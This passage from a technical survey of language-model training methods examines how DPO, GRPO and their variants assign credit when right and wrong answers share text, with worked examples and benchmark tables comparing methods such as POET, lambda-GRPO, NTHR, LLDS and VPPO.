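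Results for reward models were more mixed. A model trained on full answers from the Skywork dataset scored 75.9 percent on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, and one trained on only the first 40 percent of each answer scored 76.4. But accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7 to 70.4 percent, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4 to 81.0. Halving the human-written answers in the SHP dataset also left the overall score almost unchanged, so the effect isn't limited to text from language models.

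Qi and colleagues warn that training on the beginnings of answers may improve benchmark scores while moving the model further from what people value.

When answers are nearly identical, the usefulness of truncating them depends on where the cut falls. If the two sums keep only their first three tokens, both become "The sum is" and DPO learns nothing from them. If they keep four, they form the ideal pair, differing only in the final "17" and "18". Keeping a fixed percentage of each answer will rarely put the cut there. In mathematics the cut may often come too early, because the first error tends to occur midway through a solution, as Lai, Tian and colleagues observe.

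### Cutting both answers to equal length

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced POET, which shortens the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one. It needs no threshold and no change to the loss. The cut falls at a different position in each pair, which is meant to give early tokens more influence in training.

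The paper justifies the cut with a theorem that assumes the expected future reward is about the same after two sufficiently long openings of equal length. The proof doesn't need this assumption. As shown earlier, the best model's token scores up to any point add up to the reward so far plus the value of the current state, minus the value of the prompt. DPO on shortened answers is therefore exactly right if the labels rank the openings by reward so far plus expected future reward. However, a label given to the full answers may not fit the shortened ones.

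Xiao and colleagues shortened the longer answer in each pair, had a model complete it again, and used a reward model to check whether the ranking still held. It did in 91.4 to 98.5 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and the model. In another test, the difference in quality between completions of the two answers' openings grew quickly at first and then leveled off. Both results come from general chat data, where an answer's quality may show early. The results could be quite different for a solution with one wrong number near the end.

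The table shows the effect of adding POET to DPO, in percentage points.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, supervised | +15.6 | +10.9 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | +11.5 | +7.0 | +6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +4.5 | −5.1 | −7.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | +1.3 | −3.9 | +0.5 |

The two supervised models improved on every measure, but the two instruction-tuned models had lower raw win rates and gave shorter answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge's known preference for long answers, which is plausible on AlpacaEval 2. That explanation is less convincing for the 7.2-point loss on Arena-Hard, because that benchmark consists of technical problems where the missing text may have been useful.

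Some of POET's gain probably comes from removing length bias rather than from attention to early tokens. With SimPO, which already divides by length, POET raised the length-controlled win rate by only 1.6 to 5.8 points. The OTPO experiments are consistent with this, since most of that method's improvement came from giving both answers the same total weight.

POET cuts the longer answer in a pair to the length of the shorter one, which removes the net gradient that SimPO puts on a shared opening when the lengths differ. It doesn't change a pair that differs by a one-token substitution, because the answers are already the same length.

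## What happens in reinforcement learning when right and wrong answers overlap?

In GRPO, the right and wrong answers in a group often share text because they all come from one model. When several answers start with exactly the same words, their advantages add up on those words, and the total depends on how well these answers did compared with the rest of the group. When the text is only similar, the advantages don't add up exactly in this way, and the penalties on wrong answers can make right answers less likely.

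### A process reward inside GRPO

Suppose the model answers the question about 12 and 5 four times:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The sum is 17 in total. | 1 | +1 |
| The sum is 18 in total. | 0 | −1 |
| The sum is 16 in total. | 0 | −1 |
| 12 plus 5 is 17. | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. Each token of "The sum is" occurs in three rollouts with the same text before it, so its gradient is the same in all three. The advantages multiply this gradient by +1, −1 and −1, which add up to −1. Training therefore makes "The sum is" less likely, although one of the three rollouts reached the right answer.

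Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this total always has a simple meaning. Take k rollouts that are identical up to and including some token. Write r̄ for their mean reward, and μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the whole group. Adding up the k advantages gives

Σ (rᵢ − μ)/σ = k · (r̄ − μ)/σ

The right side is what GRPO would compute if each of the k copies of the token had a reward of r̄. In the example, r̄ is 1/3, so each copy has an advantage of −1/3 and the three advantages sum to −1. The equality still holds with the penalty for drifting from the reference model, because that penalty depends only on the token and the text before it.

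To cover the whole group, Sullivan and Koller sort the rollouts at every position into sets that share the same text up to that point, and apply the equation to each set. GRPO with outcome rewards therefore has exactly the same gradient as a method with process rewards where each step's reward is the mean outcome of the rollouts that contain it. A new step begins wherever rollouts diverge. The first rollout above has two steps, "The sum is" with a reward of 1/3 and "17 in total." with a reward of 1.

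This result and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) are both correct, although they seem to conflict. The paper proves that every token in a rollout has the same advantage and concludes that GRPO cannot identify which tokens earned the reward. But the advantages of a token's copies in different rollouts add up, and the total can differ from token to token. Once a rollout has diverged from all the others, its remaining tokens have no copies to add, so each gets the plain outcome reward. If a solution diverges after ten tokens and makes its mistake at token 300, the hidden process reward doesn't help to find the mistake.

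The hidden reward is also cruder than the token advantages that Pivotal Token Search estimates. In this group, "17" raises the share of right answers from 1/3 to 1, a gain of 2/3. GRPO compares the reward of 1 with the group's mean of 1/2, so the low share of right answers after "The sum is" still counts against the tokens that follow it. The derivation by Mishra and colleagues implies that an offset that depends only on the preceding text averages out over many samples, but in a group of four it adds noise.

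### Where the equality holds

The proof assumes that the loss divides by the total number of tokens in the group, as most libraries now do. The original GRPO loss instead divides each rollout's loss by that rollout's length. When right and wrong answers differ in length, this leaves a net gradient on their shared opening, as it does in SimPO.

The second assumption is that each batch is used for a single update, so clipping has no effect. With more updates, clipping affects right and wrong rollouts differently. If the clipping limit is 20 percent and a shared token has become 30 percent more likely since sampling, right rollouts stop pushing its probability up, while wrong rollouts can still push it down. If the token has become 30 percent less likely, only the right rollouts still change its probability, by pushing it up. Clipping therefore tends to pull shared tokens back towards their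 probabilities at the time of sampling.

Under both assumptions, the updates to an opening that the whole group shares always cancel, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) illustrates this with two solutions that both begin "Let x be the number of apples." The updates cancel even when right and wrong answers are unequal in number. With three right answers and one wrong one, the advantages total 3 × 0.58 − 1.73, which is zero apart from rounding. The paper, however, treats the cancellation as only approximate in larger groups, partly because the numbers of right and wrong answers may be unequal. A remainder does appear when the loss divides by each rollout's length or when only some of the rollouts share the opening, and it is not necessarily small.

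Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) create such groups on purpose in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* by sampling several continuations of one partial solution. They also mask the gradient on the shared part. If they normalize the rewards within that group, the mask would make no difference under these two assumptions.

### How often rollouts share a prefix

Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics problems. They checked whether some rollouts in each group still shared the same tokens after others had diverged. This happened in all but 12 of the 6,700 groups with six rollouts each, and in all 1,100 groups with 36 rollouts each.

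These figures are less impressive than they sound, because a group counts if just two of its rollouts share one more token than the whole group shares. The proportion of a rollout's tokens that lie in a common prefix is more informative. It rose steeply in both runs as accuracy levelled off, probably because the model's next-token probabilities had become more concentrated. The hidden process reward therefore matters most late in training, when the rollouts are most alike.

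### The flaw and λ-GRPO

The equation above multiplies a step's advantage by k, the number of rollouts that contain the step. Sullivan and Koller regard this as a flaw. When a common step has a positive advantage, GRPO reinforces it k times over, and the model explores fewer alternatives. When the advantage is negative, GRPO suppresses the step k times over, which also makes any excellent continuation of it less likely. The opening in the example is suppressed in this way.

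Sullivan and Koller's remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term in the loss by k. "The sum is" then gets −1/3 instead of −1. This is still negative, so the model still learns to avoid an opening from which it could reach the right answer. They acknowledge that their method only lessens this problem.

Whether the factor k is a flaw depends on the goal. If the goal is to raise the current model's expected reward as fast as possible, a step should count in proportion to how often the model takes it, which is what k measures. Rollouts with "The sum is" succeeded a third of the time and the other rollout succeeded, so on this evidence the model does better to avoid the opening. But the same update also teaches the model to write "17" after "The sum is". If it learns that quickly, the opening's low success rate will soon be out of date. Dividing by k makes the model slower to abandon openings that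 it may yet learn to complete correctly.

Sullivan and Koller first tested this on a task designed to expose the problem. GPT-2 small chose left or right four times in a row. One of the 16 paths earned a reward of 1, every other path with the same first step or first two steps earned a negative reward, and all remaining paths earned 0.7. In all six versions of the task, λ-GRPO ended up taking the best path more often than GRPO did. In one version, GRPO never took it in the last 50 training steps, while λ-GRPO took it 75 percent of the time. The GRPO models had taken the best path early in training but later stopped.

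They then trained two small models on mathematics and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks. The second column gives the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

| Model | Penalty | Before | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0 | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.04 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
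| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.04 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

λ-GRPO did better in 15 of the 20 individual comparisons. On average its best validation accuracy was more than 10 percent higher than GRPO's, and it got there in less than half as many steps. The first row is the strongest evidence. Without the penalty, GRPO made the model worse, and λ-GRPO scored 8 to 9 points higher than GRPO on the two largest benchmarks, where the standard errors are about 2 points. The second row is less convincing because the biggest gain, 10 points on AIME 2024, amounts to three problems out of 30, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 3.2 points. Each row rests on one training run per method.

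### Conflict or comparison?

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DaGRPO*, start from the same arithmetic but are much more pessimistic. They argue that when right and wrong answers share tokens in the same context, the opposing advantages erase the signal for useful patterns such as reasoning templates and correct grammar. They say the model then ignores or even unlearns these patterns, and training oscillates.

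A pattern common to all the rollouts gets no direct support, but a zero coefficient doesn't teach the model to unlearn it. Exact cancellation also can't make training oscillate, because the training code adds up the gradients before it updates the model. Xie and colleagues saw gradient norms as high as 10¹⁰ under GRPO and take these as evidence of conflict. But opposite gradients on the same token make the total smaller, so explosions on that scale must have another cause.

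DaGRPO removes whole rollouts that are too hard to tell apart. GPT-4o scores each rollout from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference solution written by DeepSeek-R1. A right answer stays in the update only if it scores at least 3 points above the highest-scoring wrong answer, and a wrong answer stays only if it scores at least 3 points below the lowest-scoring right one.

These rules can harm the patterns they are meant to protect. Suppose two right answers score 9 and 8, two wrong ones score 7 and 2, and all four begin with the same words. The wrong answer that scores 7 is close enough to both right answers that the rules exclude all three, leaving only the wrong answer that scores 2. The implementation doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that answer's advantage is −0.5. With all four answers, the advantages on the shared opening would have cancelled, but now the opening gets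 only the −0.5.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 500 steps and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. A second part of DaGRPO adds solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to each group to help with problems the model cannot yet solve.

| Method | Filters rollouts | Adds DeepSeek-R1 solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | no | no | 44.1 |
| DaGRPO, filter only | yes | no | 45.9 |
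| LUFFY, an earlier method | no | yes | 47.1 |
| DaGRPO | yes | yes | 48.8 |

The filter adds a little under 2 points with or without the extra solutions, so most of the 4.7-point gain over GRPO probably comes from the stronger model's text. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the filter alone raised the average from 57.2 to 59.9 percent. The filter's gains may not come from resolving conflicts. GPT-4o also judges the reasoning, which the outcome reward does not measure, so the filter can drop right answers that the model reached by luck. Dropping the same number of rollouts at random would help separate these explanations.

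### When zero is the right signal

A zero total on a shared token can mean that the token makes no difference, or that the group contained nothing to compare it with. Suppose the model starts its answer with "The" with probability p. The advantage of "The" over the model's average behaviour is

(1 − p) × (success rate after "The" − success rate after other openings)

If p is 0.99 and the success rates differ by 0.5, the advantage is only 0.005. In nearly every group, all the answers will start with "The", and the resulting estimate of zero is almost exactly right. If p is 0.5, the advantage is 0.25. All four answers in a group of four will still start with "The" one time in 16, and the estimate of zero is then due only to chance. Later groups will usually contain both openings, so the two can be compared.

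The same reasoning applies to Xie and colleagues' useful patterns. If correct notation helps the model succeed, GRPO will tend to make it more likely when some rollouts in a group use it and others don't. That tendency disappears once every rollout uses it.

Information is lost when a better opening is very rare. If the model starts with "The" 99 percent of the time but would always succeed with some other opening, a group of eight has only an 8 percent chance of including that opening. In the other 92 percent of groups, the advantages for "The" sum to zero, which is close to its true advantage but doesn't help the model find the better opening. Dividing by k or masking shared tokens doesn't help either, because those groups contain no other opening to compare with "The".

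Totals other than zero are uncertain too. In the example, "The sum is" has a success rate of 1/3 from only three rollouts, with a standard error of about 0.27. The gap between 1/3 and the group's mean of 1/2 could easily be due to chance.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

After the first token where the answers differ, their contexts also differ, so the exact accounting no longer applies. The interference that DPO causes in a shared suffix can then occur in GRPO as well. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that training sometimes raises the probability of right answers very little, or even lowers it. They call this lazy likelihood displacement, which is broader than likelihood displacement in DPO because it includes small gains as well as losses.

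The earlier numbers for a suffix token carry over. Let "in" have a probability of 0.9 after "17" and 0.6 after "18", with one alternative token and shared logits. Three rollouts answer 17, with advantages of +0.58, and one answers 18, with an advantage of −1.73. The logit of "in" then moves by

3 × 0.58 × 0.1 − 1.73 × 0.4 = −0.52

and the alternative's logit moves by +0.52. For a step of size 1, the probability of "in" after "17" falls from 0.9 to about 0.76. Without the wrong rollout it would have risen to about 0.93. In total the three right answers have the same weight as the wrong one, but the wrong one pushes harder at "in", as it does in DPO.

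To see how common this is, Deng, Ren and colleagues took three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and sampled eight answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. They kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they reset the model to rule out interference from other problems, made one GRPO update, and measured the average change in the log-probability of the right answers.

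In the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, right answers became less likely after the update on a substantial share of the problems. In the two Qwen models, many right answers barely gained probability. When the researchers repeated the update with the advantages of wrong answers set to zero, the gains were often several times as large. The smallest gains were on problems whose wrong answers were nearly right or had the right result in the wrong format.

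Sampling the wrong answers from the model itself doesn't prevent the problem. Ren and Sutherland had proposed making DPO more like this kind of training because the squeezing effect is strongest for answers to which the model assigns very low probability. But GRPO already trains the model on its own samples, and right answers still failed to become more likely.

The explanation resembles the one behind the CHES score. A token in a wrong answer lowers a right answer's probability in proportion to a sum over the right answer's tokens. Each term in the sum is the product of two similarities, one between the hidden states at the two tokens' positions and one between the tokens' updates to the logits. Deng, Ren and colleagues ranked every problem by a score of this kind. The ten highest-scoring problems included five of the ten with the smallest gains on one model and six on the other, compared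 with about two for a random ranking.

### Penalizing fewer tokens in wrong answers

Dropping the penalties on wrong answers, which may hold right answers back, did not improve accuracy. Trained on right answers alone, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8 percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, 1.3 points below GRPO. The gap is small, but it agrees with earlier work. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that penalizing wrong answers is useful in itself. In the one-update test, gains on some problems were also smaller when the update left out the wrong answers.

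Deng, Ren and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty on selected tokens only. Their method, NTHR (negative token hidden reward), works in three steps:

1. For each token in a wrong answer, add up its harmful influence on all the right answers in the group.
2. Set a threshold from the influence that the right answers have on one another.
3. Multiply the advantage of every wrong-answer token above the threshold by a factor below 1.

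In one example, the task is to count the odd primes less than 30. The wrong solution lists the primes correctly but leaves 29 out of the final set, so it counts eight instead of nine. NTHR flags words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which a correct solution also needs. In the one-update test, removing the penalty from the flagged tokens increased the gain of the right answers on every problem. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less.

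The score seems less suited to a prefix that right and wrong answers share exactly. The hidden states and pushes are identical in both, so a token the model is unsure about can get a high score even though the right answers already offset its penalty. Removing the penalty then creates a net reward, as lowering the weight on rejected tokens does in DPO.

Average accuracy on the five benchmarks rose in every comparison:

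| Model | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, harder training problems | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The largest gain, on the 3B model, comes entirely from AMC, a benchmark of 40 problems, where NTHR solved five more than GRPO did. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods average 33.5 and 33.6 percent. The evidence from the one-update test that NTHR identifies its target tokens is stronger than the evidence from these scores that identifying them improves reasoning.

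How much lazy right answers matter is also debatable, because the measurements cover only the right answers in the sample, and a model can become more accurate while probability moves from these to other right answers. *Token Hidden Reward*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, extends the influence score to tokens in right answers and adds a setting that controls which of them to strengthen. Strengthening the tokens that raise the probability of the sampled right answers improved accuracy when the model gave its single most likely answer, while strengthening tokens with the opposite effect improved the chance that at least one of many samples was right. Limiting the rise in the sampled answers' probability can therefore help when the model gets several attempts.

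### Collapse in agents that search

Small losses can add up over a long training run. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer factual questions by writing search queries, reading the retrieved passages, and either searching again or answering. The reward depends only on the final answer. GRPO training in this setting often collapses, with the reward dropping to zero.

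They describe three phases in a typical run. At first the reward rises while the probability of right trajectories (complete runs of searching and answering) stays flat. From about step 60 to step 120, this probability declines slowly while the reward keeps rising and the gradients look normal. After step 120 it drops sharply, the gradients explode and training collapses. In tests that applied a single update to models from steps 120 to 140, right trajectories became less likely for more than half of the questions. The model also became much less certain of each token, while the length of its responses and the share of valid searches hardly changed.

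The second phase may be fairly harmless at first, because a rising reward means the lost probability is not all going to failures. It matters as a warning, because the reward alone shows no trouble until shortly before the collapse.

Deng, Li and colleagues trace the decline partly to overlap, since a trajectory can open with a good search and still fail later. They count the first search of a wrong trajectory as correct if it retrieves the same documents as a right trajectory's search. The share of these first searches that were correct rose during training to about 60 percent at step 140. GRPO penalizes the correct searches along with the rest of the trajectory, and the probability of the first search fell faster than that of the second.

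But the penalties alone can't explain the decline. By this definition every right trajectory opens with a correct search. Take eight trajectories, three right and five wrong, and let three of the wrong ones also open with a correct search. The advantages are +1.29 and −0.77, so correct searches together receive

3 × 1.29 − 3 × 0.77 = +1.55

The advantages of the trajectories that contain a correct search can never add up to a negative number. The advantages of the whole group sum to zero, and any trajectories without a correct search are wrong and have negative advantages. If all the correct searches used the same words, GRPO would make those words more likely, or leave their probability unchanged if every trajectory in the group contained a correct search.

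The harm must therefore come from differences in wording and in the size of the updates, and the paper's theorem about low probability and similar hidden states is consistent with this. Two queries can find the same documents with different words. If the wrong trajectory's query is the less likely of the two, its tokens get a stronger downward update, and similar hidden states pass part of that update on to the right trajectory's query. The updates grow as probabilities fall, which lowers the probabilities further. Retrieved passages worsen this because they are unlike the model's own text, which makes its next-token predictions less certain. In the paper's measurements, each additional round of searching lowered the probability of the response.

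### Stopping the decline

The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when a response with a zero or positive advantage loses probability. The method treats each search or final answer as one action. For each token it computes

Δ = log π_old − log π

where π_old is the model that sampled the response, so a positive Δ means that the token has become less likely. If the Δ values of an action add up to more than zero, the loss grows by the sum of the positive ones, multiplied by a strength of 0.2. For an action with Δ values of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.05, the sum is 0.15, so the method penalizes the 0.3. If the second value were −0.4, the sum would be negative and the method would do nothing. Like DPOP, LLDS can therefore miss a loss at one token when gains at others outweigh it.

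At the first update after sampling, the two models are the same, so every Δ is zero. The penalty can only have an effect when each batch of responses gets more than one update. It limits a decline within a batch but doesn't undo declines from earlier batches.

Deng, Li and colleagues measured the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
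|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B base | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 39.6 | 48.3 |

The 3B base model tended to search only once. With a weaker penalty on final-answer tokens, meant to encourage more searching, it reached 44.0 percent. The paper reports a relative improvement of 45.2 percent over GRPO, but the improvement calculated from its averages is 41 percent.

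The GRPO figures come from the earlier Search-R1 work and describe the best model before each run collapsed. Using the best model favors GRPO, but the LLDS models could train for longer because they didn't have to stop before a collapse. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that is more stable in this setting, scored 43.1 percent with the 7B base model, so LLDS leads PPO by about 5 points there, compared with 13 over GRPO.

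LLDS has a clearer effect on stability. GRPO training collapsed within 300 steps on all four models, and adding LLDS prevented the collapse each time. On the 3B Instruct model, an LLDS strength of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while 0.2 kept training stable beyond step 500. This supports the claim that falling probabilities help to cause the collapse. However, LLDS also restrains how much the model can change in each batch, and that alone might prevent the collapse. Applying an equally strong restraint to randomly chosen tokens would test whether protecting the tokens of successful trajectories matters.

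## Do step-level and dense rewards solve the problem?

Step-level and dense rewards solve part of the problem. If a training method can locate the mistake in a failed solution, it can avoid penalizing the correct steps before it. The difficulty is then finding the mistake. In mathematics, recent methods that divide credit within an answer beat GRPO by between half a point and five points on average, but some simpler uses of step scores did worse than GRPO.

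In process supervision, a person or a model scores each step of a solution. In outcome supervision, only the end result is scored. A process reward model is trained to give the step scores. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on school-level word problems. Outcome supervision produced about as many correct final answers with less labelling, but getting the steps right required feedback on the steps or a model trained to imitate that feedback. A year later, Lightman and colleagues had people judge every step of solutions to harder problems, and used the judgements to train a verifier, a model that rates solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8 percent. But a verifier that rates finished solutions accurately won't necessarily supply good rewards for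 reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards any text that scores highly.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that process reward models often give biased scores, and that nobody can say what the right score for a step would be. Recent benchmarks therefore test whether these models can identify the first wrong step, which has a definite answer.

### Splitting a failed solution at its first error

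VPPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a process reward model only to answer that question. They first examined 3,000 wrong rollouts from training and found that 88 percent began with at least one correct step, and that on average 34 percent of the steps came before the first error.

They also took 30 competition problems and had the model continue from the correct openings of its failed attempts. It solved eight problems that it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts. However, each opening got 32 continuations, so the model may have had up to about a thousand extra attempts at each problem. The same number of fresh attempts might also have solved some of those eight.

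In VPPO, the model numbers its steps, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scores each one. The first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. In an incorrect rollout, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. All tokens in a correct rollout get 1. VPPO averages these values within each rollout, averages the results over the group, and subtracts this group mean from every token's value.

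For example, a shop sells 12 red pens and 5 blue pens at 2 dollars each and takes 4 dollars off the total. One rollout correctly finds 17 pens and 34 dollars, then subtracts 4 and gets 28. Suppose this rollout has four steps of equal length. Of three other rollouts, two reach the right answer of 30 and one goes wrong at its first step. The table shows the credit for each step of the rollout that ends in 28, before any division by the standard deviation. The last column assumes that the chance of success is 0.5 at the start and 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 after the four steps.

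| Step | Outcome reward | First-error splitting | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 5 = 17 pens | −0.50 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| 17 × 2 = 34 dollars | −0.50 | −0.06 | +0.20 |
| 34 − 4 = 28 dollars | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.70 |
| The shop charges 28 dollars | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.10 |

Outcome reward penalizes the correct multiplication as heavily as the wrong subtraction. First-error splitting removes most of the penalty on the correct steps. The four rollouts' average rewards are 1, 1, 0.25 and 0, so the group mean is 0.56 and the correct steps each get 0.5 − 0.56 = −0.06. But the last step, which only repeats the 28, gets the same penalty as the mistake.

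The last column assigns most of the blame to the subtraction and rewards both correct steps. Training code can estimate these values by sampling completions from each point (Monte Carlo sampling), as Pivotal Token Search does for single tokens. With eight completions per point, the +0.20 in the table would have a standard error of 0.22. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) evaluates only one point in each rollout. It keeps the opening, samples several continuations and scores the opening by the sum of their rewards.

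Under VPPO, a correct opening in a failed rollout gets positive credit only if the group's mean is below 0.5, which happens mainly on questions the model usually fails. If all four rollouts failed like the one in the table, the mean would be 0.25. The correct steps would then get +0.25 and the others −0.25, whereas the group would give GRPO no training signal. For an instruction-tuned model, Liu and colleagues raise any negative credit on the opening to zero.

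VPPO also changes what happens to a shared prefix. Suppose a group has one right and one wrong rollout that share their first half word for word, and the shared half is correct. Under GRPO, their updates to the shared tokens cancel. Under VPPO, with a value of 0.5 for the wrong rollout's correct opening, the mean is 0.625. Each shared token therefore gets +0.375 from the right rollout and −0.125 from the wrong one, or +0.25 in total. With one right rollout out of two and that value of 0.5, the wrong rollout never raises the probability of the shared steps, although Liu and colleagues say that both rollouts encourage them.

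Mishra and colleagues show that if GRPO with step rewards credits every token with the rollout's total reward, a late step also gets credit for rewards that earlier steps earned. VPPO avoids this by crediting each token only with rewards that arrive at or after it, so the wrong subtraction gets no credit for the correct steps before it.

### Finding the error without a separate judge

SRPO, from Samanta and colleagues, needs no process reward model. When a rollout fails, SRPO uses the same model to locate the first wrong step. It then samples four new continuations from just before that step and compares their rewards with one another. For this group, it trains only on the new tokens. Four ordinary rollouts from the start of the problem form a second group, and SRPO does not train on the failed rollout.

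In the restarted group, the shared opening therefore gets neither credit nor blame. Without the mask, the opening would receive a net update because the loss divides each continuation's contribution by its length.

Samanta and colleagues prove that if a better next step exists at only a fifth of the points the model passes through, restarting only at those points needs about 25 times fewer samples than restarting at random, up to a constant. The theorem assumes that the method recognizes these points perfectly. In practice, about half of the restarts on programming problems came after the mistake, judging by error locations from Claude Opus 4.5, so the opening still contained it. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7 percent of cases when the opening contained no mistake and in 16.3 percent when it did.

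The SRPO experiments trained two models, Qwen2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, on 400 olympiad problems. With eight rollouts per problem for every method, SRPO had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks for Qwen and on six for Olmo. The gains were uneven. On olympiad problems, Qwen scored 25.5 percent with SRPO, 25.0 with GRPO and 26.0 before training. On physics questions, it scored 45.5 percent with SRPO and 26.9 with GRPO. Because this gain is so large on a subject outside the training data, part of it may come from something other than better reasoning, such as following the answer format.

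The choice of restart point seems to matter more for the Olmo model than for the Qwen model. On physics, random restarts brought Qwen to 39.8 percent, most of the way to SRPO's score, while Olmo fell to 33.9 percent, well below the 42.3 percent it reached with GRPO. Samanta and colleagues nonetheless describe random restarts as comparable to GRPO.

Masking the opening is less safe when the model didn't write it. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) examines training in which the prompt on hard problems includes a hint or the start of a known solution. Even if the loss leaves out those tokens, the model learns to continue from help that it won't have later. The paper corrects for this by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of its probability without the help to its probability with it. If the help raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.8, then on average right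 answers keep an eighth of their credit and wrong answers count 4.5 times as much. SRPO avoids this mismatch because it restarts from text the model wrote itself.

Reasoning models sometimes state an answer partway through a rollout, and checking that answer provides a label for the steps around it. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents DASH, which checks every stated answer against the known correct one. Suppose the correct answer is 30, and a rollout reaches it but then reconsiders and ends with 28. The reasoning before the first answer gets a small positive credit, and the later reasoning gets a penalty that can triple as the text goes on. If a rollout states only wrong answers, everything before the first one gets no update, whether it is correct or not. These labels require almost no extra computation, but they can't locate an error before the first stated answer.

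### Measuring influence on the answer

Other methods give every token the sign of the rollout's verdict but redistribute the verdict's size among the tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduced OAR, which replaces one token at a time with a blank and measures how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change. Tokens with a large effect get more weight, and the weights in each rollout average 1. A version that needs less compute estimates all the effects from a single gradient calculation.

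This can hurt a correct opening in a failed rollout. In the pen problem, "17" and "34" affect the final number, so they may get large weights. Because the rollout failed, those weights multiply a negative advantage and lower the probability of the correct numbers more than GRPO would. If a correct rollout shares those tokens and has the opposite advantage, the net update raises or lowers their probability depending on which rollout gives them more weight, as with unequal token weights in DPO.

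To test whether OAR finds important tokens, Li and colleagues replaced single tokens in correct solutions with the model's second choice and checked whether the answer became wrong. OAR's weights identified such tokens much better than the entropy of the model's predictions did. The test doesn't cover failed solutions, where important tokens may be correct or mistaken.

In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) question whether a model can supply the sign of the credit by itself. They remeasured the probability of each token in 400 solutions after telling the model that the solution was excellent, and again after telling it that the solution was terrible. The probability changed noticeably under both descriptions for only 8 to 10 percent of tokens, and more than 91 percent of these moved in the same direction both times. The largest changes were on words such as "Wait",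 "But" and "Therefore", while numbers and operators hardly changed.

In a separate test, He and colleagues told the model the correct answer instead. If this changed a token's probability by more than a threshold, the direction of the change set the sign of that token's update. Depending on the threshold, this reversed GRPO's sign for about 1.5 to 5 percent of tokens, and training collapsed within about 30 updates every time. Other methods that take the sign of a token's reward from a single hint of this kind may run the same risk. The risk is lower for T-REG, which divides credit in DPO by comparing two opposite prompts, because a change common to both largely cancels.

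CSCR uses only the size of the change. It lowers the weight of the most sensitive tokens by up to 20 percent and rescales the weights to average 1. OAR favours influential tokens while CSCR reduces the weight of sensitive ones, but both may move credit from connecting words to calculations. CSCR also leaves a failed rollout's correct opening with negative credit.

### Gradients from a reward model

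In preference training there is often no final answer to check, but a reward model can score the whole response. DATC, introduced by Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, uses the reward model's gradient to estimate how the score would change if the model made a sampled token more likely. Call this estimate dₜ for the token at position t. If A is the response's advantage and T its length, the token weight is

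wₜ = T · exp(A dₜ/τ) / Σ exp(A dₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s. A high τ makes the weights more even. When A is negative, tokens whose removal should raise the reward get the largest weights. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues first standardize the values within each response and then limit the weights to between 0.25 and 4.

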